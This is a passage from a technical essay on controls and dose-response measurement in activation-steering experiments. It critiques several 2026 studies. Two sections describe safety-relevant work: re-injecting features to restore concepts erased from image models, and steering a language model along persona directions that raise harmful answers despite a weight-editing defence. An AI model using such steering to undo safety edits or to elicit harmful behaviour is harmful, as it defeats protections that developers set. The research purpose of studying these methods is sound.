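| Average of that change over 45 other prompts | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.93) | 0.09 (−0.09 to 0.24) |
| One random direction | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.27) | −0.32 (−0.50 to −0.17) |

In Llama, only the task's own function vector works, so the model responds to something specific about that vector's direction and not to length alone. This doesn't show that the dose is natural or that the vector recreates a state of the model. The natural change between the prompts fails in Llama at its own size and at 26 times that size.

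In Qwen, every vector built from the model's own activity works about as well as the function vector for the task. A vector for a different task is very unlikely to contain the past-tense rule, so the effect does not depend on that rule. These vectors may share a general component, such as a signal to apply a pattern to the query. They may also shift the state in a way that weakens the influence of the misleading examples. The random direction has about a third of the function vector's effect, so some of the effect requires no structure in the vector.

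Shih and colleagues warn against concluding that Llama responds selectively to steering and Qwen does not, because the task, layer and strength differed along with the model. Strength alone could matter, since Qwen's vectors were three times as large as Llama's relative to the natural change, and larger vectors may let more directions succeed. Repeating the Qwen comparison at 26 times the natural change would test this.

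Each vector needs a comparison with no injection as well as with other vectors, because a vector looks better than it is when compared with one that harms the answer. In Llama, the function vector beats the random one by 1.14, more than the whole reference effect, but over a quarter of that difference arises because the random vector made the answer worse than no injection did.

Random vectors did worse than the function vector in both models, so length alone does not explain the function vector's effect. In many experiments, though, random vectors reproduce part of the effect.

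### Turning a working state towards a random one

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* measures that part by changing the direction gradually. In its main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solves a maths word problem step by step. The experimenters then run the model on the same problem with a prompt that asks for the final number without any steps, and replace the last prompt token's hidden state with the state from one token of the earlier reasoning. Without this replacement, the model is right 84.6% of the time when it writes out its steps and 8.7% when it does not.

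The control uses 100 randomly chosen problems and about 65,000 transplants that had produced the right answer. For each transplanted state h, the experimenters chose a random unit vector w at right angles to it and built a new state of the same length:

h_new = ‖h‖ · (c · h/‖h‖ + √(1 − c²) · w)

Here c is the cosine between the new state and the original. The control includes only successful transplants, so the success rate is 100% at c = 1. It falls to 82.5% at c = 0.75, 67.0% at 0.5, 33.3% at 0.25 and 20.7% at 0, where the direction is entirely random.

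At a cosine of 0.5, the random part is 87% as long as the whole state, yet two thirds of the transplants still succeed. The later layers evidently tolerate a lot of random noise, presumably because it barely overlaps with the directions they read. Since the length never changes, the steady fall in success is good evidence that direction matters. But lowering the cosine both removes the original content and adds noise, so the curve does not show which of the two causes the failures.

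The 20.7% figure is hard to interpret because the experimenters selected only successful transplants. They left out failed ones because noise could turn some of them into successes by chance, but a random control should count chance successes. Across all transplants, the real states succeeded about 20% of the time in early layers and about 30% in middle and late layers. A fair comparison would test random vectors on the same unselected set of problems, positions and layers.

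Random vectors may also succeed by causing the model to write out its reasoning. After a transplant, the model sometimes wrote out full reasoning despite the instruction, and it was then right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Any disturbance with this effect can therefore lead to the right answer without supplying it, and the same may be true of some of the real states. A state from the reasoning about a different problem would test this better than a random direction, because it has a realistic length and direction and may carry the signal to reason in steps, but can't contain the solution.

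### Passing the random control without specific content

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, give a clear example of a vector that beats random directions although its specific content hardly matters. They studied video models, not language models, but the logic of the intervention is the same. They attached a small memory to one system, DINO-WM, which predicts how a scene will continue. The memory stores earlier states, retrieves some of them when the camera returns to a place, and adds the result to the current representation. They replaced only the retrieved vector at the moment of use and measured how much of the memory's benefit remained, with the same kind of ratio as in a rescue.

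On the Ego-Exo4D video dataset, turning the injected vector away from a direction that worked, while keeping its length fixed, made the benefit collapse. This random control doesn't establish that the model depends on what the memory contains, because replacing the correct memory with one from an unrelated scene preserved nearly all of the benefit. Values built only from training videos, such as an average over many memories, did the same, though they contain nothing about the scene in question. Such values also recovered essentially the full benefit on a second dataset, 7-Scenes, and about 70% on a third, TUM.

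Tiwari and colleagues call this representation repair, meaning that the injected vector makes the current representation work better without supplying information about the past event. The constant vector 10u in the previous section did the same, with a recovery of 0.8 on an A prompt. A random vector of length 10 in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically change the recovery by about 0.01, so the constant vector would easily beat a random control of the same length.

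The same method does detect specific content when a model uses that content. SAM 2 uses a stored memory of an object to follow it through a video. When Tiwari and colleagues replaced that memory with another object's, SAM 2's accuracy score fell from 0.926 to 0.182, on a scale up to 1. Replacing it with an average of other objects' memories gave a score of 0.126.

In a third system, WorldMem, which generates Minecraft scenes, the result depended on how closely the substitute resembled the correct memory. A memory from a different journey through a different landscape kept 43.7% of the benefit in image quality, while a memory of the wrong place on the same journey kept 94.1%. Testing only the first substitute would have overstated the benefit of remembering the right place, because most of the loss came from changing the general surroundings. An experimenter can attribute to the content only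 the difference in effect between the true vector and the closest substitute.

### Replacing a state instead of zeroing it

The choice of substitute matters just as much when an experiment removes content. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to switch between writing text and taking latent steps. In a latent step, the model produces no word, and its last hidden state becomes the next input. Special tokens mark where these steps begin and end, so experimenters know where to intervene. From their interventions, Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs problem-specific computation that contributes causally to the answer.

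To support such a claim, the experimenter has to separate the effect of losing the content from the effect of an abnormal input. Setting a latent state to zero removes both its content and its length, and a normalisation layer cannot scale a zero vector up to the standard size. The next layer then receives an input unlike any it had in training. Replacing the state with a random vector of the same norm removes the content but keeps the length. If this reduces accuracy much less than zeroing does, most of the damage from zeroing comes from the abnormal input. If accuracy barely falls, the later steps hardly use the content.

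To test whether the content is specific to the problem, the experimenter would need to replace the latent state with one from another problem. A large loss under random replacement would not show this, because a random vector is also an abnormal input. If accuracy held with the state from another problem, the model would need only some ordinary latent state. If accuracy fell as much as it did with a random vector, the case for problem-specific content would be much stronger.

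### Why a random direction is a weak rival

In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. In the running example, a random vector of length 5 therefore moves the coordinate along u by about 0.08, while the content vector moves it by 5. The random vector's effect is about as small along any other single direction that later layers might read. So the random vector is much less likely to have an effect than the content vector of the same length, and nearly any vector built from real hidden states will do better than a random one.

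A stronger rival should resemble the content vector in everything except the content. These are the main candidates:

| Rival of the same length | What it shares with the content vector | What the experimenter can rule out if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length | Any vector of this length restores the answer |
| Shuffled-label vector | Length, source prompts, directions in which states usually vary | Any realistic displacement restores the answer |
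| Average vector over all answers | Length, ordinary position of the state | The injection only repairs the damaged state |
| Another task's vector | Length, method of construction, general signals such as "follow the examples" | A general signal restores the answer |
| Another answer's vector | All of the above, and the task | Any answer to this kind of question has the same effect |

To make a shuffled-label vector, the experimenter takes the hidden states that produced the content vector, assigns the labels A and B at random, and subtracts one group's average from the other's as before. If each group contains n states with covariance matrix Σ, the result varies around zero with a covariance of about 2Σ/n. This vector is also random, but it tends to lie along the directions in which the model's states naturally vary. The model is often more sensitive to those directions, as Aparin and Gaintseva's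 rotation experiment suggested.

The shuffled vector is shorter than the one from the true labels. Suppose the running example has 256 matched pairs whose differences are each 20 units long. Swapping the labels at random within pairs gives an average difference about 1.25 units long, compared with 5 for the true labels, so the experimenter has to lengthen the shuffled vector fourfold to match. Kazei used a related control, a probe trained on shuffled labels.

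The most informative comparison is with a vector for a different answer, because we can predict what the model should say. If a vector for Paris restores "Paris" after erasure, a vector of the same size for Rome should make the model answer "Rome" instead. This test requires at least three possible answers. With only A and B, if the vector for A is u, the vector for B is −u, and the comparison shows only that reversing the vector reverses the effect.

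When a rival vector from another task succeeds, as in Qwen, it may be because it overlaps with the content vector. A rival with a cosine of 0.3 to u carries 30% of the content dose. The experimenter should report this cosine, remove the overlapping part, restore the vector's original length and test again. If the rival still works, the content direction cannot explain why.

Matching lengths can also put a comparison vector at a disadvantage. Suppose the natural contrast has length 5 for the content being tested and length 8 for the other task. When the other task's vector is scaled to length 5, it is only about 0.6 of its natural size and may fail for that reason alone. Testing it at length 8 as well shows whether it still fails at its natural size.

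One rival of each kind is seldom enough. Shih and colleagues used a single random direction per model, and their intervals describe how its effect varies across prompts. They don't show what a different random direction would have done. In these two models the effects had opposite signs, so a single draw can be misleading. With n rivals of one kind, k of which do at least as well as the content vector, the chance that a vector no different from its rivals would rank so high is

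p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With fewer than 19 comparison vectors, p cannot reach 0.05 even if the content vector beats them all. Random and shuffled-label vectors are easy to produce, so using 100 or more is practical. Vectors for other tasks and answers are scarcer, so it is more useful to report each of their results separately.

These comparisons should be made at natural size. Shih and colleagues tested competing vectors only at 77 and 26 times the natural change, because the function vector had almost no effect at natural size. Their comparison shows which directions work when the injection is very large, and the ranking could differ at natural size.

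## How is a dose-response curve measured and read?

A dose-response curve plots a model's behaviour against the size and sign of the injected vector. A rescue at one dose gives a single point on that curve. A sweep over many doses also shows how sharply the answer changes with dose, whether a smaller vector would have been enough, and at what dose the text becomes incoherent. The shape of the curve depends on the model, the score, the spacing of the doses and how the experimenter averages over prompts.

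### Running the sweep

1. Use one set of prompts to fix the direction, layer, token positions and unit of dose. Keep the positions and the duration constant during the sweep, because adding a vector to every token is a larger intervention than adding it once.
2. Choose the doses in advance. Include zero, at least one negative dose, some doses below natural size, the natural ones and a few far above. In the running example, after erasure has set the coordinate to zero, a reasonable list is −12.5, −5, 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5, 15, 20, 50 and 100. The doses 7.5 and 12.5 recreate the typical coordinates of B and A prompts, 15 is the top of the ordinary range, and the last two show where the text breaks.
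3. At every dose, record the answer margin, whether the model's actual answer is correct, and a measure of text quality, such as a coherence rating.
4. Keep a separate curve for each prompt.
5. Run the rival vectors from the previous section at the same lengths, because their ranking can change with the dose.
6. If the sweep is meant to find a single best dose, fix that dose and then test it once on new prompts.

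The negative doses help detect the problem seen in Kazei's Llama test, where pushes in both directions raised the refusal score. If the vector's content matters, reversing a small vector should move the margin in the opposite direction.

### Five measures of a curve

The slope is the change in the margin per unit of dose, fitted over the natural range. In the running example it is 0.4 per unit, or 2 per natural contrast.

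The onset dose is the smallest dose at which the score differs from its zero-dose value by more than a stated amount. If that amount is a statistical threshold, the onset depends on the number of prompts. For example, if the average change in margin has a standard error of 0.4 and the experimenter requires a change of two standard errors, the threshold is 0.8. With a slope of 0.4, the onset is at a dose of 2. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and move the onset to 1, although the model is the same. A fixed change in margin is a better criterion. The measured onset is also always one of the tested doses, so the spacing between doses limits its precision.

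The plateau is the level at which the score stops changing as the dose grows. The dose where the plateau begins matters as much as its level, because very large vectors also produce a plateau when they overwhelm the rest of the state.

The half-maximal dose takes the score halfway from its zero-dose value to the plateau. It can't be estimated reliably if the sweep ends before the plateau. For a rescue, the dose that gives a recovery of 0.5 is often more useful, because it depends on the clean margin and needs no plateau. On an A prompt in the running example, that dose is 6.25.

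The break dose is the lowest dose at which text quality falls below a limit set in advance. An answer that returns only above the break dose is poor evidence of a rescue.

### One response, several curves

Suppose each prompt's margin rises linearly with dose, with a slope of 0.4. A typical A prompt has an erased margin of −4, so its answer flips at a dose of 10. If 100 A prompts have erased margins spread evenly between −2 and −6, their answers flip at doses between 5 and 15, or 0.5 to 1.5 times the average threshold.

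| Dose | Margin, typical prompt | Chance of A when sampling between A and B | Higher-scoring answer, typical prompt | Correct answers among 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | B | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 12% | B | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | tie | 50 |
| 12.5 | 1 | 73% | A | 75 |
| 15 | 2 | 88% | A | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | A | 100 |

Plotted against dose, the margin is a straight line, the chance of sampling A is an S-shaped curve, and the higher-scoring answer is a step. Each prompt switches at a single dose, but that dose varies across prompts, so the accuracy in the last column rises gradually.

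Averaging the margins can mislead in the same way. If each margin jumped from −4 to 1 at its own threshold, the average over 100 prompts with evenly spread thresholds would still rise in a straight line between doses of 5 and 15. The individual margins at a dose of 10 would distinguish jumps from gradual rises. Half would be at −4 and half at 1 if they jumped, but they would be spread between −2 and 2 if each rose in a straight line.

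Sampling can also create an apparent onset. Taimeskhanov and colleagues estimated how often a concept appeared in steered text by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every dose. They point out that the underlying probabilities may change while the relevant tokens remain too rare to appear. For example, if steering raised the chance of a concept appearing in a completion a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, the expected number of cases in 384 completions would still be below one. The curve would look flat until the concept became common enough to appear in the samples.

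### Why a correct answer can rise and then fall

The same paper analyses a simplified model that explains several of these shapes. Each context has its own freely learned vector, and a matrix converts that vector into logits without any normalisation. Each token belongs to one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. If the experimenter then adds α times a mean-difference vector, these assumptions imply

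p_α(z) = p₀(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where p₀(z) is the original probability of token z, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it.

A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average of M across all tokens. Increasing α shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises that average. The average eventually exceeds the M of most tokens, and their probabilities begin to fall, while the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. The theorem therefore predicts a single peak for most tokens, at a dose that varies from prompt to prompt. In tests on real models, most of the tokens that Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted had such a peak, and a few kept rising.

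An experimenter should record the model's actual answer along with the margin, because the margin can keep rising after the model stops answering A. The running example shows this if we add a third token, a dash, whose logit is 20 below B's after erasure and rises by 1 relative to B's per unit of dose. The margin of A over B still rises by 0.4 per unit. The probability of A peaks at about 96% near a dose of 20, and the dash becomes the most likely token at a dose of about 27. At a dose of 30, A has a probability of only 12%, although its margin over B has reached 8 and the recovery is 2.4.

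The theory also describes the damage to ordinary text. Near zero dose, cross-entropy grows with the square of α, at a rate set by how much M varies among the tokens the model might produce. Doubling a small dose therefore doubles its effect on the margin but quadruples the damage. This result is limited to small doses and to the text on which the model was trained.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a steering strength in two steps. The first finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. The second picks, from the strengths below it, the one that produces the concept most often without losing more than a set amount of quality. The first step is a good way to set the upper end of a rescue sweep. The second selects a dose because it works, so it is better suited to producing an effect than to testing whether the natural dose has one.

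### A behaviour that switches on between two doses

In *SKILL2STEER*, Li and Chen (2026) report a case where partial strength does not produce a partial effect. They trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates parameters for another network, to convert a written description of an agent's skill into changes to the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. The task was to answer questions using a search tool. They then multiplied the changes by different factors and tested the model on 1,500 questions that usually need only one fact.

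| Strength | Exact-match accuracy | Characters per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | 2,238 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 2,247 |
| 0.5 | 34.1% | 2,315 |
| 1.0 | 46.6% | 45 |
| 1.5 | 22.2% | 5,790 |

At full injection strength, the model almost always searched first and then gave a short answer. At half strength, it still wrote long passages and was less accurate than without the injection. Li and Chen conclude that the injection switches on a discrete mode once its strength passes a threshold.

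The lengths support part of this conclusion. If only 2% of the steps had kept their old length, they would account for the whole 45-character average, so nearly all the questions must have changed mode between doses 0.5 and 1.0. The paper reports no dose between those two and gives only averages, so each question might have jumped at its own threshold, or the answers might have shortened smoothly over that range.

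The design may also contribute to the sharp peak. Li and Chen trained the hypernetwork at one strength, so there was no reason for the result to work equally well at others. The intervention isn't a fixed vector either. At each of 36 layers it adds

Δh = α · W_up · σ(W_down · h)

where the hypernetwork supplies the two matrices and σ is a smooth nonlinear function. Each addition depends on the current state, which the earlier additions have already changed, so doubling α does not simply double the total change.

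The comparison injections were tested only at full strength. On a subset of 600 questions, random changes of the same norm gave accuracies of 37.3% and 40.2%, compared with 40.5% without an injection, so the direction matters. The particular skill does not seem to matter, since on the full set a description from an unrelated domain gave 47.9%, compared with 46.6% for the correct one. The injection switches on a general tendency to search and answer briefly, which a more finely spaced curve could not have revealed.

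### Internal scores that improve while the text collapses

Text quality needs its own curve because measurements inside the model can keep improving after the output has become useless. In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) built a vector from an instruction to speak concisely and added it halfway through a small Qwen model at strengths from 0.1 to 1.5. Zhao measured the internal effect by ranking the vocabulary by its scores at the final layer and recording the positions of three words from the instruction.

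| Strength | Rank of the target words (lower is stronger) | Average length of the text, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,684 | 209 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 181 |
| 1.0 | 390 | 145 |
| 1.5 | 274 | 42 |

The rank improves at every step, but beyond a strength of about 1.0 the text degenerates into fragments or disappears. Zhao puts the usable range at roughly 0.3 to 1.0. Choosing the strength by rank alone would mean picking 1.5, the worst of those tested.

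Length is an ambiguous measure of damage here because a vector for concise speech is supposed to shorten the text. A fall from 209 to 145 characters could be success, damage or some of each. Only judging the text separately can distinguish them, and the method of judging needs checking too. Zhao compared keyword rules for other behaviours with a language model judge on 500 outputs, found that the two agreed little more than expected by chance, and withdrew two conclusions based on the rules.

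Some internal scores also rise simply because adding a vector to a state moves the state towards that vector, even if the model does nothing with it. To measure this effect, Zhao added the vector to saved states without running the model. At the injection layer, this addition alone produced 123% of the observed rise in alignment with the target words, so the model's own processing had slightly reduced the rise. He attributes all of the rise five layers later to the model's computation, but the residual stream also carries the injected vector to that layer, so the vector's direct contribution should be subtracted there too.

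### Putting erased concepts back into image models

The shape of the curve near the top of the dose range matters most when the experimenter selects the dose that works best. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) selected the dose this way in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* when testing diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many steps. Developers can edit a diffusion model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, such as a cat. They tested whether an injection could bring the concept back.

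Shi and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They ran both through the original model and used sparse autoencoders to break its hidden states into features. At three places in the network, they chose ten features that responded less to the concept after the edit. They multiplied the original model's average difference between the paired prompts on those features by α and added the result to the edited model at every image position and denoising step.

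An α of 1 therefore adds the average natural difference on the chosen features. Shi and colleagues tested α values of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so five of the seven added more than that difference. For each combination of concept and erasure method, they chose the α that gave the highest average concept-detector score on a separate set of scenes.

Of 72 such audits, 51 selected a strength of 16 or 32, and 31 of those selected 32, the top of the grid. Every audit that counted as a recovery used a strength of at least 8. The unit may exaggerate how excessive these strengths are, because it averages the difference over the whole image. If a cat fills an eighth of the image and causes all of the difference, the difference where the cat appears is eight times the average. However, the injection adds the same amount everywhere, including the background.

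If the best dose is the largest in the grid, the sweep has not found the peak or the plateau. The half-maximal dose is then unreliable, and a failure may only mean that the vector was too small. Of the 31 audits whose best dose was 32, 16 did not count as recoveries, so they show only that the concept did not return at the tested doses. Extending the grid would show whether a larger dose works, but a vector that succeeded at 64 would be even further from natural size. Shi and colleagues had already extended the grid once, from 8 to 32, and kept the wider grid after their first test on an artistic style peaked at 8.

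An early sweep for one cat model had a less regular shape. The share of images that passed the detector's threshold was 0.50 at a strength of 4, 0.03 at 16 and 0.40 at 32, so a sweep that stopped at 16 would have missed the second rise. That rise may not be a second recovery, because the threshold for cats was only about 0.003 on a scale up to 1, and images that barely differed from complete failure could pass it. Shi and colleagues later abandoned this kind of score.

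A score can also be high when the rest of the image has been lost, which is the visual equivalent of broken text. With one choice of injection sites, the detector found bicycles in nearly all of the rescued images, but repeated bicycle frames had covered the scenes. The prompts described a person with a bicycle, and a person remained in only 1% of these images, compared with at least 99% before the injection.

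### A range check that large vectors can pass

Shi and colleagues also checked whether each coordinate of the injected states stayed within its usual range, defined as the 0.1th to 99.9th percentile of the edited model's ordinary values. At the selected strengths, 0.42% of the values fell outside this range, compared with 0.22% without an injection and 0.32% for the original model when it drew the concept. They caution that the values could still be abnormal in combination.

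The check is also weak because a long vector can move each coordinate only slightly if there are thousands of them. For example, a state of norm 100 might have 4,096 coordinates that vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 100/64, or about 1.56. By definition, 0.2% of ordinary values lie outside the percentile limits. Adding a vector of length 20, spread evenly over the coordinates, raises this share only to 0.24%. A vector of length 50, which is ten natural contrasts in the running example, raises it to 0.50%. The earlier range check, which uses the coordinate along the vector itself, would detect the shift far more easily.

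The dose also depends on the timing and duration of the injection, not only its strength. Shi and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.24 when they injected throughout the denoising process, 0.19 when they injected only during the first half of the steps, and 0.09 when they injected only during the second half. The same strength therefore has different effects at different times, and halving the duration is not equivalent to halving α.

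### A dose chosen on the test data

If an experimenter picks the best dose in a sweep and reports its success rate on the same prompts used to pick it, that rate is usually too high. Suppose a vector has a true success rate of 10% at each of seven doses, and the experimenter tests each dose on a different set of 40 prompts. The highest of the seven observed rates will average about 17%. If all the doses use the same 40 prompts, the results are correlated and the bias is usually smaller, but choosing the maximum still favours lucky outcomes.

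Shi and colleagues avoided this error by choosing α on separate scenes, but some of their other choices drew on the test results. They adopted a different way of averaging the feature differences because it succeeded on one more validation image, then changed back when it reduced successes on the test images from four to one out of 40. They also ran a second method of choosing injection sites on test scenes they had already inspected, and their main table shows the better of the two results for each model. They describe all the results as exploratory for these reasons.

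They later rebuilt the test for one cat model and fixed every setting, including a strength of 32, before generating images of new scenes. The injection produced a detectable cat in 7 of 48 images, and a random vector of the same length produced none. The earlier success rate for this combination was 76%, but that test kept only cases where the original model had drawn a cat, so the two rates are not directly comparable. In the new test, the original model itself passed the detector in only 21 of 48 images. The effect persisted with settings fixed in advance, but seven successes were too few to meet their earlier criterion for a recovery.

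### Comparing the curves of two models

A second model can show whether an edit has changed the response to an injection. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why training a language model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a cautious one, then took the main directions in which the hidden states differed.

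Adding these directions to the original model increased the share of harmful answers from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the dose rose. A random vector of the same length had no effect at any dose. At least 98% of the answers remained coherent, so incoherent text cannot explain the rise. Nadaf summarises the rise with a slope of 2.21 (95% interval 0.50 to 3.98). If the doses were evenly spaced, the curve gets steeper at every step, so a single slope describes it poorly.

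The share of harmful answers fell above this range. An answer counted as harmful only if a judge model also rated it as coherent, and much of the text at these doses was incoherent. At the next dose up, 87% of the coherent answers were harmful. The overall share therefore fell because the text became less coherent, not because the directions had lost their effect.

Nadaf then built a "defended" model by removing the directions from the weights that write into the residual stream. He injected the directions into the defended and the unedited model and measured the margin between harmful and harmless continuations on 75 prompts. He argues that if the edit had removed the disposition, the defended model should need a larger dose and respond less steeply. Both models had an onset dose of 0.15, and the ratio of their slopes was 1.21, so the defended model showed no sign of a weaker response. The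 random vector never reached the onset threshold.

The comparison tests how the model reads the directions more than whether it can still produce them. The edit changed the weights that write to the residual stream, while the injection supplies the missing content from outside. If later layers read that content as before, the response should be about the same even if the edited model can no longer write it. Nadaf has separate evidence that the edited model can still write it. When he extracted the directions again from that model, about 97% of what he found lay in the subspace he had tried to clear.

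His definition of onset also misses one possible benefit of the edit, because he measured each model against its own margin at zero dose. In the running example, an edit that lowered the erased margin from −4 to −6 without changing the slope would leave the onset the same but raise the flip dose, the dose at which the answer flips, from 10 to 15. Halving the slope would double both the onset and the flip dose. To tell such edits apart, an experimenter should also report the starting margin and the flip dose.

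This comparison measured margins rather than generated text, so it does not show whether the models wrote coherent answers at the onset dose. In another attempted test, Nadaf found that coherence collapsed near a dose of 0.1. If the two tests used the same unit and setup, the onset dose of 0.15 was above the dose at which coherence collapsed.

### When a flat curve comes from the software

Experimenters usually inject a vector with a hook, a function that changes the hidden state while the model runs. If the hook is attached to the wrong component or edits an unused copy of the state, the model runs normally and the curve is flat for a reason unrelated to the vector.

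Zhao's measurements include a simple way to detect this. He compared attention patterns with and without an injection after layer 12. The difference was exactly zero in the earlier layers, as expected, because they run before the injection. In the later layers it was between 0.012 and 0.020. The zeros show that the change did not begin too early, but a hook that never ran would also produce them. The differences in the later layers show that the hook ran.

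A hook can also run at the wrong time. When Li and Chen applied their injection only while the model generated text, and not while it read the prompt, accuracy on the single-fact questions fell to 23.9%, about half the accuracy with the full injection and well below the 38.5% with no injection. Testing only this version would have suggested that the learned changes were harmful.

If one of the sweep's very large doses, a vector as long as the whole hidden state, leaves the output identical to the last decimal place, the hook has almost certainly failed. The most direct test is to read the coordinate along u immediately after the edit. In the running example, that coordinate should equal the dose at every point of the sweep, and the next layer should receive the edited state.

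## Does a graded response show that the vector belongs to a code the model uses?

Suppose a rescue vector steadily raises the answer margin as its dose grows and lowers it when the experimenter reverses the vector's sign, all within the natural range. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the vector belongs to a code the model uses, meaning a representation whose values affect later layers according to what those values mean. If later layers use the coordinate along u as a quantity, they should produce a graded response at natural size. A vector that only disrupts the model should instead lower the margin in both directions, and a vector that forces an answer should need a dose far outside the natural range.

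Epidemiologists reason in a similar way. In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?*, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. One was a "biological gradient", such as the rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Hill thought this gradient added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers die of the disease more often. He cautioned that the exposure is often hard to measure, that an irregular curve would weaken the case without necessarily destroying it, and that none of the nine is conclusive or indispensable.

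Hill needed the dose-response gradient because he could only observe smokers, and something else about them might have explained their deaths. In a rescue experiment, the experimenter adds the vector and keeps everything else the same, so the vector undoubtedly causes the change. A dose-response curve is much weaker evidence about what the vector represents in the model, which is still an open question.

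### Nearly every direction gives a graded response

Let M(h) be the answer margin as a function of the hidden state, and let g be its gradient, the vector of rates at which the margin changes with each coordinate of h. For a small dose α along a unit vector u,

M(h + αu) ≈ M(h) + α(g·u)

The change is proportional to α and reverses with its sign for any direction that is not exactly at right angles to g. A model also gives essentially the same margin every time for the same prompt and dose, so there is almost no measurement noise. A meaningless direction can therefore produce a perfectly straight dose-response line.

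The slope, g·u, distinguishes one direction from another. It equals the length of g times the cosine between g and u. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with g, so its slope is about 1/64 of the steepest possible. In the running example, the response would be graded along both the content direction u and the unrelated direction w, but the slope is 0.4 along u and 0.04 along w. If w is a typical random direction, g has a length of about 2.56, and its cosine with u is 0.16. The slope along u is then ten times the typical random slope, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

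Checking for a graded response is still useful because a failure is informative. If small positive and negative doses both lower the margin, the first-order term is too weak to dominate, and the effect probably comes from disturbing the state.

A steep slope also doesn't show that the vector belongs to a code the model uses. The direction g has the steepest slope because of how the experimenter chose it. In the running example its slope is 2.56, more than six times that of u. An experimenter can compute g for any differentiable model and any pair of answer tokens, even if the model has random weights.

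### Amplifying the most sensitive directions

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, measured dose-response curves for directions chosen in this way. They studied latent reasoning models, which take latent steps like those of Yang and colleagues' model. They call the resulting hidden states latent thoughts. In their main experiments, they used versions of GPT-2 small trained either to follow logical relations through a graph or to solve arithmetic word problems.

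At each thought position, they computed the gradient of the loss on the correct answer for many problems and kept the leading directions, which together accounted for 95% of the gradients' squared length. With P as the projection onto these directions, they changed each thought h to

h_new = h + (s − 1)Ph

The factor s multiplies the part of the thought that lies in the sensitive directions. A factor of 0 erases that part, 1 leaves it unchanged, and the largest factor tested was 100. The control applies the same scaling in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed in a model trained with Coconut, a standard method for latent reasoning.

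| Factor s | Graph problems, gradient directions | Graph problems, random directions | Arithmetic, gradient directions | Arithmetic, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 65.7 | 79.9 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 17.2 | 0.3 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| 100 | 34.4 | 1.2 | 85.7 | 85.4 |

On the graph problems, the response to the gradient directions is graded and clearly larger than for the random control. Yet the model's accuracy did not depend on those directions. Erasing them left accuracy at 98.0%, and removing the latent thoughts altogether left it at 97.8%. The effect also appears only at very large factors. At a factor of 100, the added vector is about 2.6 times as long as the thought.

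Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's use of its latent thoughts is a matter of degree, and that even thoughts that seem to be bypassed have some influence. The graph results support a weaker claim, that the answer is sensitive to these directions when an intervention pushes hard enough along them. Aswal and colleagues come close to this reading in their limitations section, where they describe the method as locating sensitivity without identifying what the directions mean, and warn that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range.

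On arithmetic, erasure showed that the model depended much more on the gradient directions than on random ones, but the dose-response curves did not. Erasing the gradient directions cut accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while erasing random directions left it at 34.6%. Under amplification, both curves rose smoothly, and between factors of 5 and 25 the random directions changed more answers than the gradient directions did.

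As in Tang and colleagues' comparison, subspaces of equal dimension can give unequal doses. For arithmetic, the doses were close. The gradient part was about 37% as long as the thought, and a random subspace of the same dimension would typically contain about 41% of the thought's length. For the graph problems, the figures were 2.6% and about 12%. The random vectors there were nearly five times as long but still changed far fewer answers, so the gradient directions have a larger advantage than the table suggests.

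### Why a sensitive direction can also pass at natural size

Requiring a natural-size change does not exclude directions chosen for their effect on the output. Let δ be the average difference between the states on A and B prompts. To first order, replacing the whole state with its counterpart changes the margin by g·δ. Now replace only the coordinate along the gradient's direction, ĝ. That coordinate changes by δ·ĝ and the slope is ‖g‖, so the margin changes by

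(δ·ĝ) × ‖g‖ = g·δ

This equals the effect of replacing everything. In the running example, with δ equal to 5u, the coordinate along ĝ differs by only 0.78 between A and B prompts. With a slope of 2.56, replacing that coordinate changes the margin by 2, as much as replacing the full natural difference of 5 along u. Yet about 98% of the squared length of ĝ lies in directions where A and B prompts do not differ on average, so the intervention pushes mostly in those directions, by an amount set by a small natural difference along u.

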